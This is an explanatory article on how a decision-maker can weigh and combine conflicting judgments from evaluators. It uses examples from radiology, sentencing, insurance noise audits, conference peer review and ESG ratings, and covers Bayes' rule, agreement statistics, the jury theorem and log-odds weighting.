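# How to decide when evaluators disagree: weighting and combining conflicting judgments

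## What it means for evaluators to conflict

People who have to decide something often ask others to judge it first. A journal editor collects referees' reports, a court hears expert witnesses, and a central bank polls its committee. When the judgments conflict, whoever asked for them needs a way to turn them into one view or action. Work on this problem comes from statistics, decision theory, social choice theory (the mathematics of voting and other collective decisions) and the part of epistemology that deals with disagreement.

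A doctor has a patient with a small hazy spot on a lung scan. Five specialists look at the scan. Three say the spot is cancer and two say it is harmless, so at least two of them are wrong. The doctor has to choose today between ordering a biopsy, which carries risks, and waiting some months to scan again.

Splits like this are common. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, two chest radiologists and three radiologists in training read 60 cases with hazy ("subsolid") nodules. Of the 600 pairs of readings, 234 (39%) differed on the recommended follow-up, and in 165 the difference meant a major change in the patient's care. The two chest radiologists agreed with each other more than the trainees did. But experienced readers also disagree, especially when the question is more detailed. In *Interobserver agreement regarding the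 Fleischner Society diagnostic criteria for usual interstitial pneumonia*, chest radiologists read 44 scans for a pattern of lung scarring. They gave matching answers on a simple two-way score in 38 cases but named the same most likely diagnosis in only 13.

Some conflicts can be left alone because they don't change what anyone does. In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs*, seven readers sorted 160 screening scans into the categories of a standard reporting scheme. They chose different categories in 29% of reading pairs, but the patient's care would have differed in only 8%. Disagreement can also be more common where it matters most. Two readers independently examined the mammograms of each of over 400,000 women in the English screening programme. Most of the agreement came from easy cases, and *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between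 mammography readers* reports a lower rate of agreement for the women who had cancer.

An *evaluator* is a person, body or system that reports a judgment to a *decision-maker*, who receives the judgments and must form a single view or act. Each reported judgment is a *signal*, and signals come in four kinds. A specialist can give a yes-or-no verdict ("cancer"), a probability ("70% likely to be cancer"), a score ("suspicion 4 out of 5") or a ranking ("of these three nodules, the upper one worries me most, then the left one").

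The kind of signal affects how much conflict the decision-maker sees. If specialists report only a verdict, two who put the chance of cancer at 55% and 45% appear to disagree, while two at 55% and 95% appear to agree, even though their estimates are much further apart. A ranking also loses information, because it shows the order of the nodules but not how much more likely one is to be cancerous than the next.

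An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns every possible set of individual signals into one collective result. Majority voting is one such rule, and so is "always follow the oldest specialist". Five yes-or-no verdicts have 32 possible combinations, and if a rule can give yes, no or a tie for each, there are 3 to the power 32 possible rules, nearly two quadrillion. Hardly any of them are sensible, and to choose among those that are, the decision-maker has to know what the rule is for.

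### Finding the truth or settling a compromise

When specialists disagree about whether a spot on a scan is cancer, their verdicts are evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on what they want. The doctor wants the rule that gets that fact right as often as possible. Five partners in a medical practice who disagree about its opening hours have a different kind of conflict. One wants evening appointments and another wants to be home by five, and neither is mistaken. There is no correct answer for their votes to reveal, so they need a settlement that treats them fairly or serves their wishes best overall.

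The economist Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, distinguishes a "rationalist" approach, which attributes differences of opinion to mistakes about the merits of the options, from a "relativist" one, which attributes them to differences in preferences or values. Young argues that the rationalist view is less naive than it sounds, because people often share an aim and disagree only about the means. For example, the members of the US Federal Reserve Board may all want the highest long-run growth and still disagree about whether to raise interest rates. One of the choices really is better for growth, even if nobody can tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets the condition that the correct answer must not depend on who is in the group, how they discuss the matter or how they vote.

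The two tasks are easy to confuse because the arithmetic can be identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives three arguments for using majority rule to choose between two options. The procedural argument is that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. The argument from truth is that, under suitable conditions, a majority is more often right than a single voter. The argument from satisfaction is that majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side. All three support the same method of counting votes, so a committee can use it without settling which argument it relies on.

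The difference becomes clear when the evaluators have unequal stakes. Suppose a nurse and two doctors must choose between two rotas. The nurse works most of the nights, and her preferred rota would give her 5 units of well-being. Each doctor prefers the other rota and would gain 2 units from it. A majority vote would choose the doctors' rota, which produces 4 units in total instead of 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that total well-being is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. With weights of 5, 2 and 2, the nurse's rota wins by 5 to 4.

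The hospital then asks the same three people which rota leads to fewer medication errors. Suppose each of them judges such questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. If the hospital keeps the weights of 5, 2 and 2, the nurse decides alone and the answer is right 60% of the time. With equal votes it is right 64.8% of the time (all three are right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2%). So the weights that suit the compromise make the answer less accurate. If one doctor has a better record of predicting errors, her vote on errors should count for more. But that record gives her no extra claim over who works nights, and a heavier vote there would break the equal treatment that the procedural argument depends on.

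For rankings, seeking the truth and seeking a compromise can be partly reconciled. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) distinguishes the ranking most likely to be true from the ranking closest to those the voters submitted. Young shows that these are the same ranking if every evaluator has the same better-than-even chance of ordering any two options correctly and all errors are independent. That ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest of the evaluators' pairwise judgments. If some evaluators are more accurate than others, their judgments should get more weight when the aim is to find the true ranking, but there is no reason to do this when the aim is compromise.

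Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, starts from the common voting rules and asks whether each one picks the most likely correct outcome under some pattern of independent errors. Only some do. Without the independence requirement, every rule passes, so the test can't distinguish between them. Anyone who says that a rule finds the truth is therefore making a claim about how evaluators err, and it should be possible to state and check that claim.

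Many real conflicts involve both tasks. Two specialists may agree that the spot has a 20% chance of being cancer and still give opposite advice. One thinks missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, so she recommends a biopsy whenever the probability is above 10%. Her colleague thinks it is only twice as bad, so his threshold is one in three. More evidence about the spot might lead them to the same advice by moving the probability above or below both thresholds, but they would still disagree about how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The patient may have a better claim than either specialist to set that ratio. The doctor does better to ask the specialists for the probability and to settle separately how bad each mistake would be.

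Evaluators' motives also differ between the tasks. An evaluator who wants a particular result may gain by misreporting, so theorists ask whether a rule is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no evaluator can get a result they prefer by giving a false signal.

The theory first concerned truth, then compromise between preferences, and later partly returned to truth. In his 1785 *Essay* on the probability of majority decisions, the French mathematician Condorcet treated votes as judgments that can be right or wrong. He argued that a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters is more reliable than any one of them (the jury theorem). He also found that majorities over three or more options can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The jury theorem was largely forgotten after his death. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied preferences instead, and proved that no method of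 combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of plausible conditions. Most of the field also studied preferences for decades afterwards. Duncan Black drew attention to Condorcet again in 1958, though he rejected the idea that an election could have a correct result. From 1986 some theorists of democracy began to defend that idea, and Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, argued that Condorcet had found a statistically correct rule for finding the ranking most likely to be correct. In 2002 List and Pettit applied Arrow's approach to yes-or-no judgments on logically linked questions, which brought judgments of fact back to the centre of the theory.

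### Reliability, odds and Bayes' rule

The doctor's question has a correct answer, so she can treat each verdict as evidence and ask how much it should change her mind. To do this, she needs to know each specialist's *reliability*, the probability that the specialist's verdict is correct on questions of a given kind. (Researchers who study juries call this competence.) A specialist can be right often without being informative. If 95% of such spots are harmless, a specialist who always says "harmless" is right 95% of the time but gives her no evidence about any particular spot. In the examples below, a reliability of 0.8 therefore means that the evaluator is right 80% of the time when the true answer is yes and 80% of the time when it is no.

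She also needs a *prior probability*, which is how likely she thinks cancer is before she hears from anyone. It is convenient to write probabilities as *odds*. For a probability p the odds are p/(1 − p), so 50% is 1 to 1 (even odds), 80% is 4 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before × (probability of the signal if the answer is yes ÷ probability of the signal if the answer is no)

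Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds start even and an evaluator of reliability 0.8 says "yes". The evaluator had probability 0.8 of saying this if the correct answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the odds become 4 to 1. If a second evaluator, equally reliable and independent, then says "no", the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and the odds return to even.

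Multiplying is tedious with many evaluators, so people often take natural logarithms and add instead. A probability of 50% has *log-odds* of 0. A "yes" from an evaluator of reliability 0.8 adds about 1.39, and a "no" subtracts the same amount.

Here is how several combinations of verdicts would change two different priors if the evaluators were independent and each had a reliability of 0.8.

| Verdicts | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
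|---|---|---|
| One yes | 80% | 31% |
| One yes, one no | 50% | 10% |
| Three yes, two no | 80% | 31% |
| Five yes | 99.9% | 99.1% |

An even split returns the doctor to her prior, not to fifty-fifty. If only one such spot in ten is cancer, a three-to-two vote for cancer still leaves cancer less likely than not. When evaluators are equally reliable, only the margin matters, so a three-to-two vote for cancer is as strong as a single yes.

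Young works through a vote of 55 to 45 among people who are each right 60% of the time. With even odds at the start, the majority's answer is about 58 times as likely as the other, a probability of 98.3%. The same formula gives the same figure for a vote of ten to none, yet most people would trust the unanimous ten far more than the hundred who nearly tied. If all the voters are independent and right 60% of the time, that extra trust is misplaced. But ten such voters would agree unanimously only about 0.6% of the time, whereas a hundred would cast 55 or fewer correct votes about 18% of the time. The ten-to-none vote therefore gives some reason to doubt the assumptions. The ten may be better judges than assumed, which would justify more trust, or they may have copied one another, which would justify less.

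The assumption most likely to fail is *conditional independence*: once the true answer is known, knowing one evaluator's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Two good evaluators will still often agree under this assumption, because both are tracking the same fact. From even odds, one "yes" from an evaluator of reliability 0.8 raises the chance that a second such evaluator says "yes" from 50% to 68%, even though the two are conditionally independent. The assumption fails when evaluators share a source of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems warns that secret or separate voting isn't enough to prevent this, since evaluators who never meet can still share misleading evidence, training or a noisy room. Five specialists who look at the same blurred image in separate rooms may all be misled by the blur. If the second evaluator merely copies the first, two yeses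 leave the odds at 4 to 1, whereas two independent yeses would have raised them to 16 to 1. The *effective number of evaluators* is the number of independent evaluators who would provide as much information as the dependent ones, and for the copying pair it is one.

Assuming conditional independence, we can also estimate how often evaluators will disagree when they are all doing their job properly. Two independent evaluators of reliability 0.8 will contradict each other 32% of the time, and a panel of five will be unanimous only about a third of the time. So the split over the scan is not by itself a sign that any of the five specialists is careless or biased.

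When evaluators report probabilities, the decision-maker can combine them into one, which is called *pooling*. The quality to check first in this case is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated evaluator calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weak requirement, because even an evaluator who gives every case the same probability can meet it. Suppose 10 of 100 spots are cancer. A specialist who says 10% for every spot is perfectly calibrated. Her colleague, who has also seen the patients' older scans, says 40% for 20 of the spots and 2.5% for the other 80. If 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 turn out to be cancer, he is perfectly calibrated too. Neither has made a mistake, but they give different probabilities for every patient because he has seen scans that she hasn't.

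## Finding out why the evaluators disagree

The best way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause, so it helps to find the cause before combining the judgments. When two specialists disagree about a patient and only one has seen the older scans, the doctor can probably narrow the gap by sending those scans to the other. But if one specialist rates every spot as more suspicious than it is, more scans won't help, and the doctor should lower that specialist's figures instead. Here are five common causes of disagreement, with a test and a remedy for each.

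| Source of conflict | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Have the same evaluator judge the item again | Average more judgments, or use a fixed formula |
| Constant bias | Compare the evaluators' average scores over the same items | Subtract each evaluator's usual excess |
| Different evidence | Let the evaluators exchange their evidence and judge again | Give all of them all the evidence |
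| Different criteria | Ask for a separate score on each component | Decide which criteria count, then ask again |
| Interest in the result | Ask who gains from each answer | Remove the stake, or find an evaluator without one |

These tests can mislead. An evaluator who remembers an item will tend to repeat her first answer, so the retest should come after a delay, with the item mixed in among others. A specialist who receives the most worrying referrals will have a high average score without being biased, so evaluators' averages must be compared on items they have all scored. When evaluators exchange evidence, a junior one may defer to a senior one. Asking her which fact changed her mind helps detect this.

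### Splitting error into bias and noise

Suppose a specialist measures the same nodule on four occasions and gets 10, 14, 11 and 13 mm. A surgeon then removes the nodule and finds that it is 10 mm across. The specialist's errors are 0, 4, 1 and 3 mm, and the average of their squares is (0 + 16 + 1 + 9)/4, or 6.5. Her average measurement is 12 mm, so her *bias*, meaning her average error, is 2 mm. Her measurements also scatter around their own average, by −2, +2, −1 and +1 mm. The average square of that scatter is 2.5, and this is her *noise*. Because deviations from an average always sum to zero, the two parts add up exactly:

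mean squared error = bias² + noise (here 6.5 = 2² + 2.5)

Splitting the error into bias and noise shows how much each remedy can achieve. If the doctor averages four measurements with independent scatter, the noise falls to a quarter, about 0.6. The bias stays, so the expected squared error is still about 4.6. If she instead takes one measurement and subtracts the 2 mm bias, the expected squared error is 2.5.

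She can make that subtraction only because the surgeon found the true size. Noise is easier to detect, because measurements of 10 mm and 14 mm for the same nodule can't both be right, whatever its true size. Collins points out in *Noise* that this makes noise measurable even in decisions whose results take years to appear. Comparing averages shows only how biased the evaluators are relative to one another. If all five specialists measure 2 mm too high, their averages will match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

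Retests of professionals have found plenty of noise. Collins reports that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was 0.63 (1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none). When programmers estimated the same project twice, their two estimates differed by a median of 71%.

### Noise audits of insurers and judges

In *When noise influences decision making*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue that better judgment requires reducing noise as well as bias. Much of their evidence comes from *noise audits*, in which many professionals independently judge the same cases. In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman describes one at an insurance company. The company created realistic cases, such as a financial firm seeking insurance against fraud, and about 50 specialists put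 a dollar value on each.

The auditors measure noise by dividing the difference between two specialists' figures by the average of the two. Premiums of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so the result is 67%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives a median of 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for adjusters, who value claims. At 55%, if one underwriter would charge a customer $10,000, another would charge about $17,600. Kahneman and colleagues also asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they expected, and the median answer was 10%. Collins describes similar measurements of ten kinds of decision at two financial firms, with averages of 48% and 60%. Experience didn't appear to reduce the noise.

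These figures show how far apart the specialists are, but not why they differ. If one underwriter always charges 50% more than her colleagues, the company can correct her premiums. If her premiums vary from day to day, it needs to average several people's figures or use a formula. An audit that collects only one judgment per person on each case can't distinguish her day-to-day variation from a lasting disagreement with her colleagues about that case.

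*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) illustrates the difference between harshness and inconsistency with three imaginary judges who each sentence the same case three times. Judge X gives 3, 4 and 2 years, Judge Y gives 5 years every time, and Judge Z gives 4, 6 and 2 years. Judge Y is consistently harsher than Judge X. Judge Z's average is between theirs, but a defendant could get 2 years or 6 from Judge Z.

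In 1979, interviewers for Clancy and colleagues' survey visited 264 federal judges and asked each of them to sentence the offenders in the same 16 imaginary bank robberies and frauds. Each case consisted of seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*, the book by Kahneman and colleagues. Clancy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between judges. But each judge sentenced each case only once, so some of the disagreement could arise because the same judge would give a different sentence on another day. Clancy and colleagues accept that some of it might disappear if judges had more than seven facts, as they would in court.

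The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes an earlier study, from 1974, in which judges read reports based on 20 real cases and chose sentences. In one case, the harshest and most lenient sentences were more than 17 years apart. A few judges were consistently harsh or lenient, which is constant bias relative to their colleagues. The Commission attaches more importance to another pattern, in which some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. Subtracting each judge's average severity wouldn't correct that. The pattern seems to reflect different criteria, but agreeing on criteria may not be enough either. The Federal Judicial Center, which published the study, concluded that settling the judges' disagreements about particular issues in the cases would do little to reduce the disparity.

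### Two committees judge the same papers

Peer review offers a larger test with real decisions. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and 166 papers completed the process. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the selection, analysed the reviewers' scores for all 1,678 submissions. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's constant bias, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27.

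Constant bias therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Removing it raises the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores from 0.46 to 0.50. The reviewer's own opinion accounts for nearly half, and it could include random error and differences in expertise and criteria. To separate out the random error, the conference would have needed reviewers to score the same paper twice.

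Averaging should reduce the effect of personal opinions. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees would have a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's value for two single reviewers. The correlation may have been lower than expected because members of a committee discussed the papers with one another, so they shared opinions, and perhaps errors, that the other committee didn't have.

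### Measuring agreement

The two committees of 2014 made these decisions:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

They agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74%. But both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed even if they had decided by lottery. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

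Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would both have accepted a paper 6.9% of the time (0.259 × 0.265) and both rejected it 54.5% of the time (0.741 × 0.735), so chance agreement is about 61.3%. The committees actually agreed on 74.1% of the papers. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33, which is a third of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1).

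*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference received over five times as many papers. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% if they had decided at random, which gives a kappa of 0.34. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, about the same as in 2014. So the growth of the conference doesn't seem to have made its decisions less consistent. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

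Raw agreement is especially misleading when one answer is rare. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers that a committee recommended for a talk or a special mention, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. The committees would still have agreed on 95% of all papers, because both would have rejected nearly all of them, but kappa would have been only 0.08.

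Kappa in this form compares two evaluators who sort items into categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works for scores, for any number of evaluators, and when some scores are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the scores were paired at random. For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. Suppose two readers score three nodules, giving the first 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 5 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The average across all pairs of the six scores is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83.

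Alpha is also sensitive to constant bias, which doesn't affect a correlation. If the first reader scores the nodules 1, 3 and 5 and the second scores them 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is 1 but alpha is 0.55.

Even high values of these coefficients don't show that the evaluators are right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but bad. Unanimity within a committee isn't proof either, since in 2021 the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. If each paper has a correct decision, one committee must be wrong whenever they split, so a split rate of 23% means that the committees are wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. The agreement rate doesn't set a maximum for error, because both committees can be wrong about the same paper.

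Measuring accuracy requires an outside standard. Cortes and Lawrence used citations over the following seven years, which they admit is an imperfect measure. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between review scores and citations (0.05). Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but not strong ones. However, the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect.

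### Different evidence and different criteria

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers let the senior members of split committees read the other committee's reviews and asked for their views. This resembles the exchange test, but it came too late to change the decisions. In 48% of the responses, the members said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The responses covered fewer than half of the split papers, and people may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

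Some splits arose because one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw fatal. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Pointing out a flaw can resolve a disagreement when one committee has missed it, but when the committees disagree about how serious it is, someone also has to decide how serious a flaw must be to justify rejection.

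Component scores help to locate such differences. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract opinions from peer reviews and sort them by criterion. Reviews included both positive and negative opinions about the paper's contribution to its field for 65% of papers, its clarity for 60%, its soundness for 42% and its compliance with requirements for 8%. Vaguer criteria seem to produce more conflict. However, they counted a conflict even if both opinions came from the same review, so these figures may overstate the disagreement between reviewers.

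The most detailed component study, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), compared six agencies' ratings of the environmental, social and governance records of the same 924 firms in 2014. Investors use these ratings to choose shares. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, and Krippendorff prefers values above 0.8 and considers 0.667 the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

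Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices. For each agency, they worked out which category weights best reproduced its overall ratings. They then divided the differences between agencies into three parts:

- *Scope* accounted for 38%. One agency may include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- *Measurement* accounted for 56%. Two agencies may both include labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
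- *Weight* accounted for 6%. Two agencies may consider the same categories but attach different importance to them.

The study isolated measurement by recalculating each pair of ratings with only the categories that both agencies covered and the same weights for both. Getting the agencies to agree on weights would do very little to help an investor reconcile their ratings. Data from 2017 gave similar results. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

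Part of the measurement share reflects different criteria rather than error, since an agency that judges labour practices by staff turnover may have a different idea of what good labour practices are. But agencies also disagreed about plain facts. Whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board is public information, yet the correlation between agencies' scores on it was only 0.59.

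Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency gave a firm a high score in one category, it tended to give that firm high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. If an overall impression influences every component, the component scores will partly repeat the original disagreement instead of explaining it. A decision-maker can reduce this risk by having different people score different components.

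One remedy would be to make all agencies use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, expects company ratings to keep diverging because there is no single measurable outcome to check them against. A credit rating, by contrast, predicts whether a borrower will default, which can eventually be checked. Investors who use company ratings have to decide what they care about and find the agency whose method fits.

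### Interest in the result

Asking who gains can make one explanation less likely, as in the same study. Companies pay for their own credit ratings, so they can shop around for a generous agency. Investors pay for the environmental and social ratings, so Berg and colleagues rule out this kind of shopping as a cause of the divergence. They suggest investigating whether agencies have other incentives that contribute to the rater effect.

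An evaluator with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Suppose one of the five specialists works at a clinic that earns money from biopsies, and she recommends a biopsy more often than the others do. She may be biased, or she may be better at spotting cancer. The doctor could ask all five to judge scans from patients who will have their biopsies elsewhere, and compare her recommendations with those of the other four. If she recommends biopsies just as often for these patients, money is a less likely explanation. If her rate drops to theirs, the doctor has good reason to seek advice from someone whose clinic doesn't profit.

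## Weighting yes-or-no verdicts by reliability

Even after the doctor has shared the older scans and corrected the biases she can find, her five specialists may still disagree. She can count votes if they are equally reliable, but otherwise she needs to know how many weaker specialists it takes to outweigh a stronger one. She can calculate this exactly if she knows how reliable each specialist is and if their errors are conditionally independent. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice, but the ideal case shows what she should try to approximate.

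### Condorcet's jury theorem

The simplest case is the one Condorcet studied. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state his jury theorem with five assumptions:

- There are two possible answers and exactly one is correct.
- Before anyone votes, both answers are equally likely.
- The evaluators' verdicts are independent.
- All evaluators have the same reliability, p.
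- The group adopts the answer that gets most votes.

If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. At exactly one half, size makes no difference. (The theorem compares odd-numbered groups, which can't tie.)

| Number of evaluators | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
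|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 7 | 29% | 71% | 97% |
| 13 | 23% | 77% | 99% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |

To see why a larger panel helps, suppose two evaluators join a panel of three, and each of the five is independently right 60% of the time. The newcomers change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. The original majority is wrong by one vote 28.8% of the time, and both newcomers are right 36% of the time, so they correct a wrong result in 10.4% of cases. The original majority is right by one vote 43.2% of the time, and both newcomers are wrong 16% of the time, so they overturn a correct result in 6.9% of cases. The panel's accuracy therefore rises by about 3.5 points, from 64.8% to 68.3%.

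The assumption of equal reliability matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems calls unequal ability the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better, because new members may be much worse than the existing ones. For example, a majority vote among three evaluators with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 is right 91.8% of the time. Adding two more evaluators with a reliability of 0.6 lowers this to 87.7%.

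A small group can do worse than a coin toss even when its members' average reliability is above one half. Suppose one evaluator is always right and two others are each right 28% of the time. Their average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time. Grofman and colleagues report that as a group grows very large, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% if the average stays above one half, however much reliability varies among the members.

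### Deriving the weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same rule, which Shapley had proved separately in 1979. They later learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics.

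The rule follows from Bayes' rule in three steps. Take an evaluator who is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct. A "yes" from her multiplies the odds for yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. If the evaluators are conditionally independent, the decision-maker can multiply the effects of all their verdicts. From even odds, this gives:

odds for yes = (product of p/(1 − p) for everyone who said yes) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) for everyone who said no)

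Taking natural logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-odds for yes = (total weight of those who said yes) − (total weight of those who said no), where each evaluator's weight is ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds are positive exactly when yes is more likely than no. So the decision-maker should add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

No other rule can be right more often, because for each of the 32 possible patterns of five verdicts, the weighted vote selects the answer that is more likely to be correct. A different rule could only select a less likely answer for some pattern or break a tie differently. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) prove the result in essentially this way in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, and note that machine learning practitioners call the rule naive Bayes.

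| Reliability | p/(1 − p) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Shapley and Grofman print smaller weights, such as 0.9542 for a reliability of 0.9. They call these natural logarithms, but the values are base 10. Changing the base multiplies every weight by the same number, so their conclusions still hold.

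The weights rise steeply as reliability approaches 100%. Raising an evaluator's reliability from 90% to 99% adds more weight than raising it from 50% to 90%, because it cuts her errors from one in ten to one in a hundred. Her weight depends only on her own reliability, so it stays the same on any panel. Her influence depends on the other members' weights too, so her verdict can decide every question on one panel and never affect the outcome on another.

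### A panel of five

Suppose two of the doctor's specialists are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. Grofman devised this example, and it prompted Shapley to derive the theorem. Shapley and Grofman compare three ways of using the panel:

| Rule | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Follow one of the two strong members | 90.0% |
| Simple majority | 87.7% |
| Weighted vote | 92.7% |

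Each strong member has a weight of 2.20 and each weak member 0.41. When the two strong members agree, they decide the verdict, because their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the 1.22 of all three weak members. When they disagree, their weights cancel out and the majority of the weak members decides. The strong members are both right 81% of the time. They split 18% of the time, and the weak majority is right in 64.8% of those cases, which adds 11.7 points. The weighted vote is therefore right 92.7% of the time.

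The weighted vote and the simple majority differ only when the two strong members oppose all three weak ones. Suppose the strong members say yes and the weak ones say no. The strong members multiply the odds by 9 × 9 = 81 and the weak ones divide them by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, so the odds for yes are 24 to 1, whereas a simple majority would choose no. Using the reliabilities themselves as weights would produce a tie, with 1.8 on each side.

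The odds are useful as well as the winning answer. When the strong members split and the weak ones divide two to one, the winning answer has only a 60% chance of being right. In that case, a doctor who knew only that the panel is right 92.7% of the time would be far too confident.

Many other weights would give the same results. Shapley and Grofman show that the winner never changes with weights of 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each weak one, or with weights of 0.47 and 0.02. So the doctor doesn't need exact reliabilities here. If the strong members are 90% reliable, the same rule is best whenever the weak members share a reliability between 50% and 81%. But only log-odds weights work on every panel without adjustment.

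The weights also understate how much a strong evaluator adds to a large panel. Berend and Kontorovich multiply each evaluator's weight by the amount by which her reliability exceeds one half, and sum the results to get the "committee potential". The probability that the weighted vote is wrong is at most e raised to minus half the potential, and this probability approaches zero only if the potential grows without limit. An evaluator with a reliability of 0.9 adds 0.88 to the potential, and one with a reliability of 0.6 adds 0.04. The strong evaluator's verdict has only 5.4 times the weight, but she is also right more often, so by this measure she is worth about 22 weak ones. The bound is loose for small panels. For the panel of five, it allows an error rate of up to 39%, while the true rate is 7.3%.

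### Following one evaluator or counting heads

Sometimes the best weighted vote amounts to following one person. In a panel with reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third evaluator outweighs the other two together, so her verdict always wins and the panel is right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a simple majority.

If the first evaluator's reliability rises to 0.65, her weight becomes 0.62. Her weight and the second evaluator's now add up to 1.02, which is more than the third's. Any two evaluators can therefore outvote the other one, so the weighted vote always gives the same verdict as a simple majority and is right 71.9% of the time.

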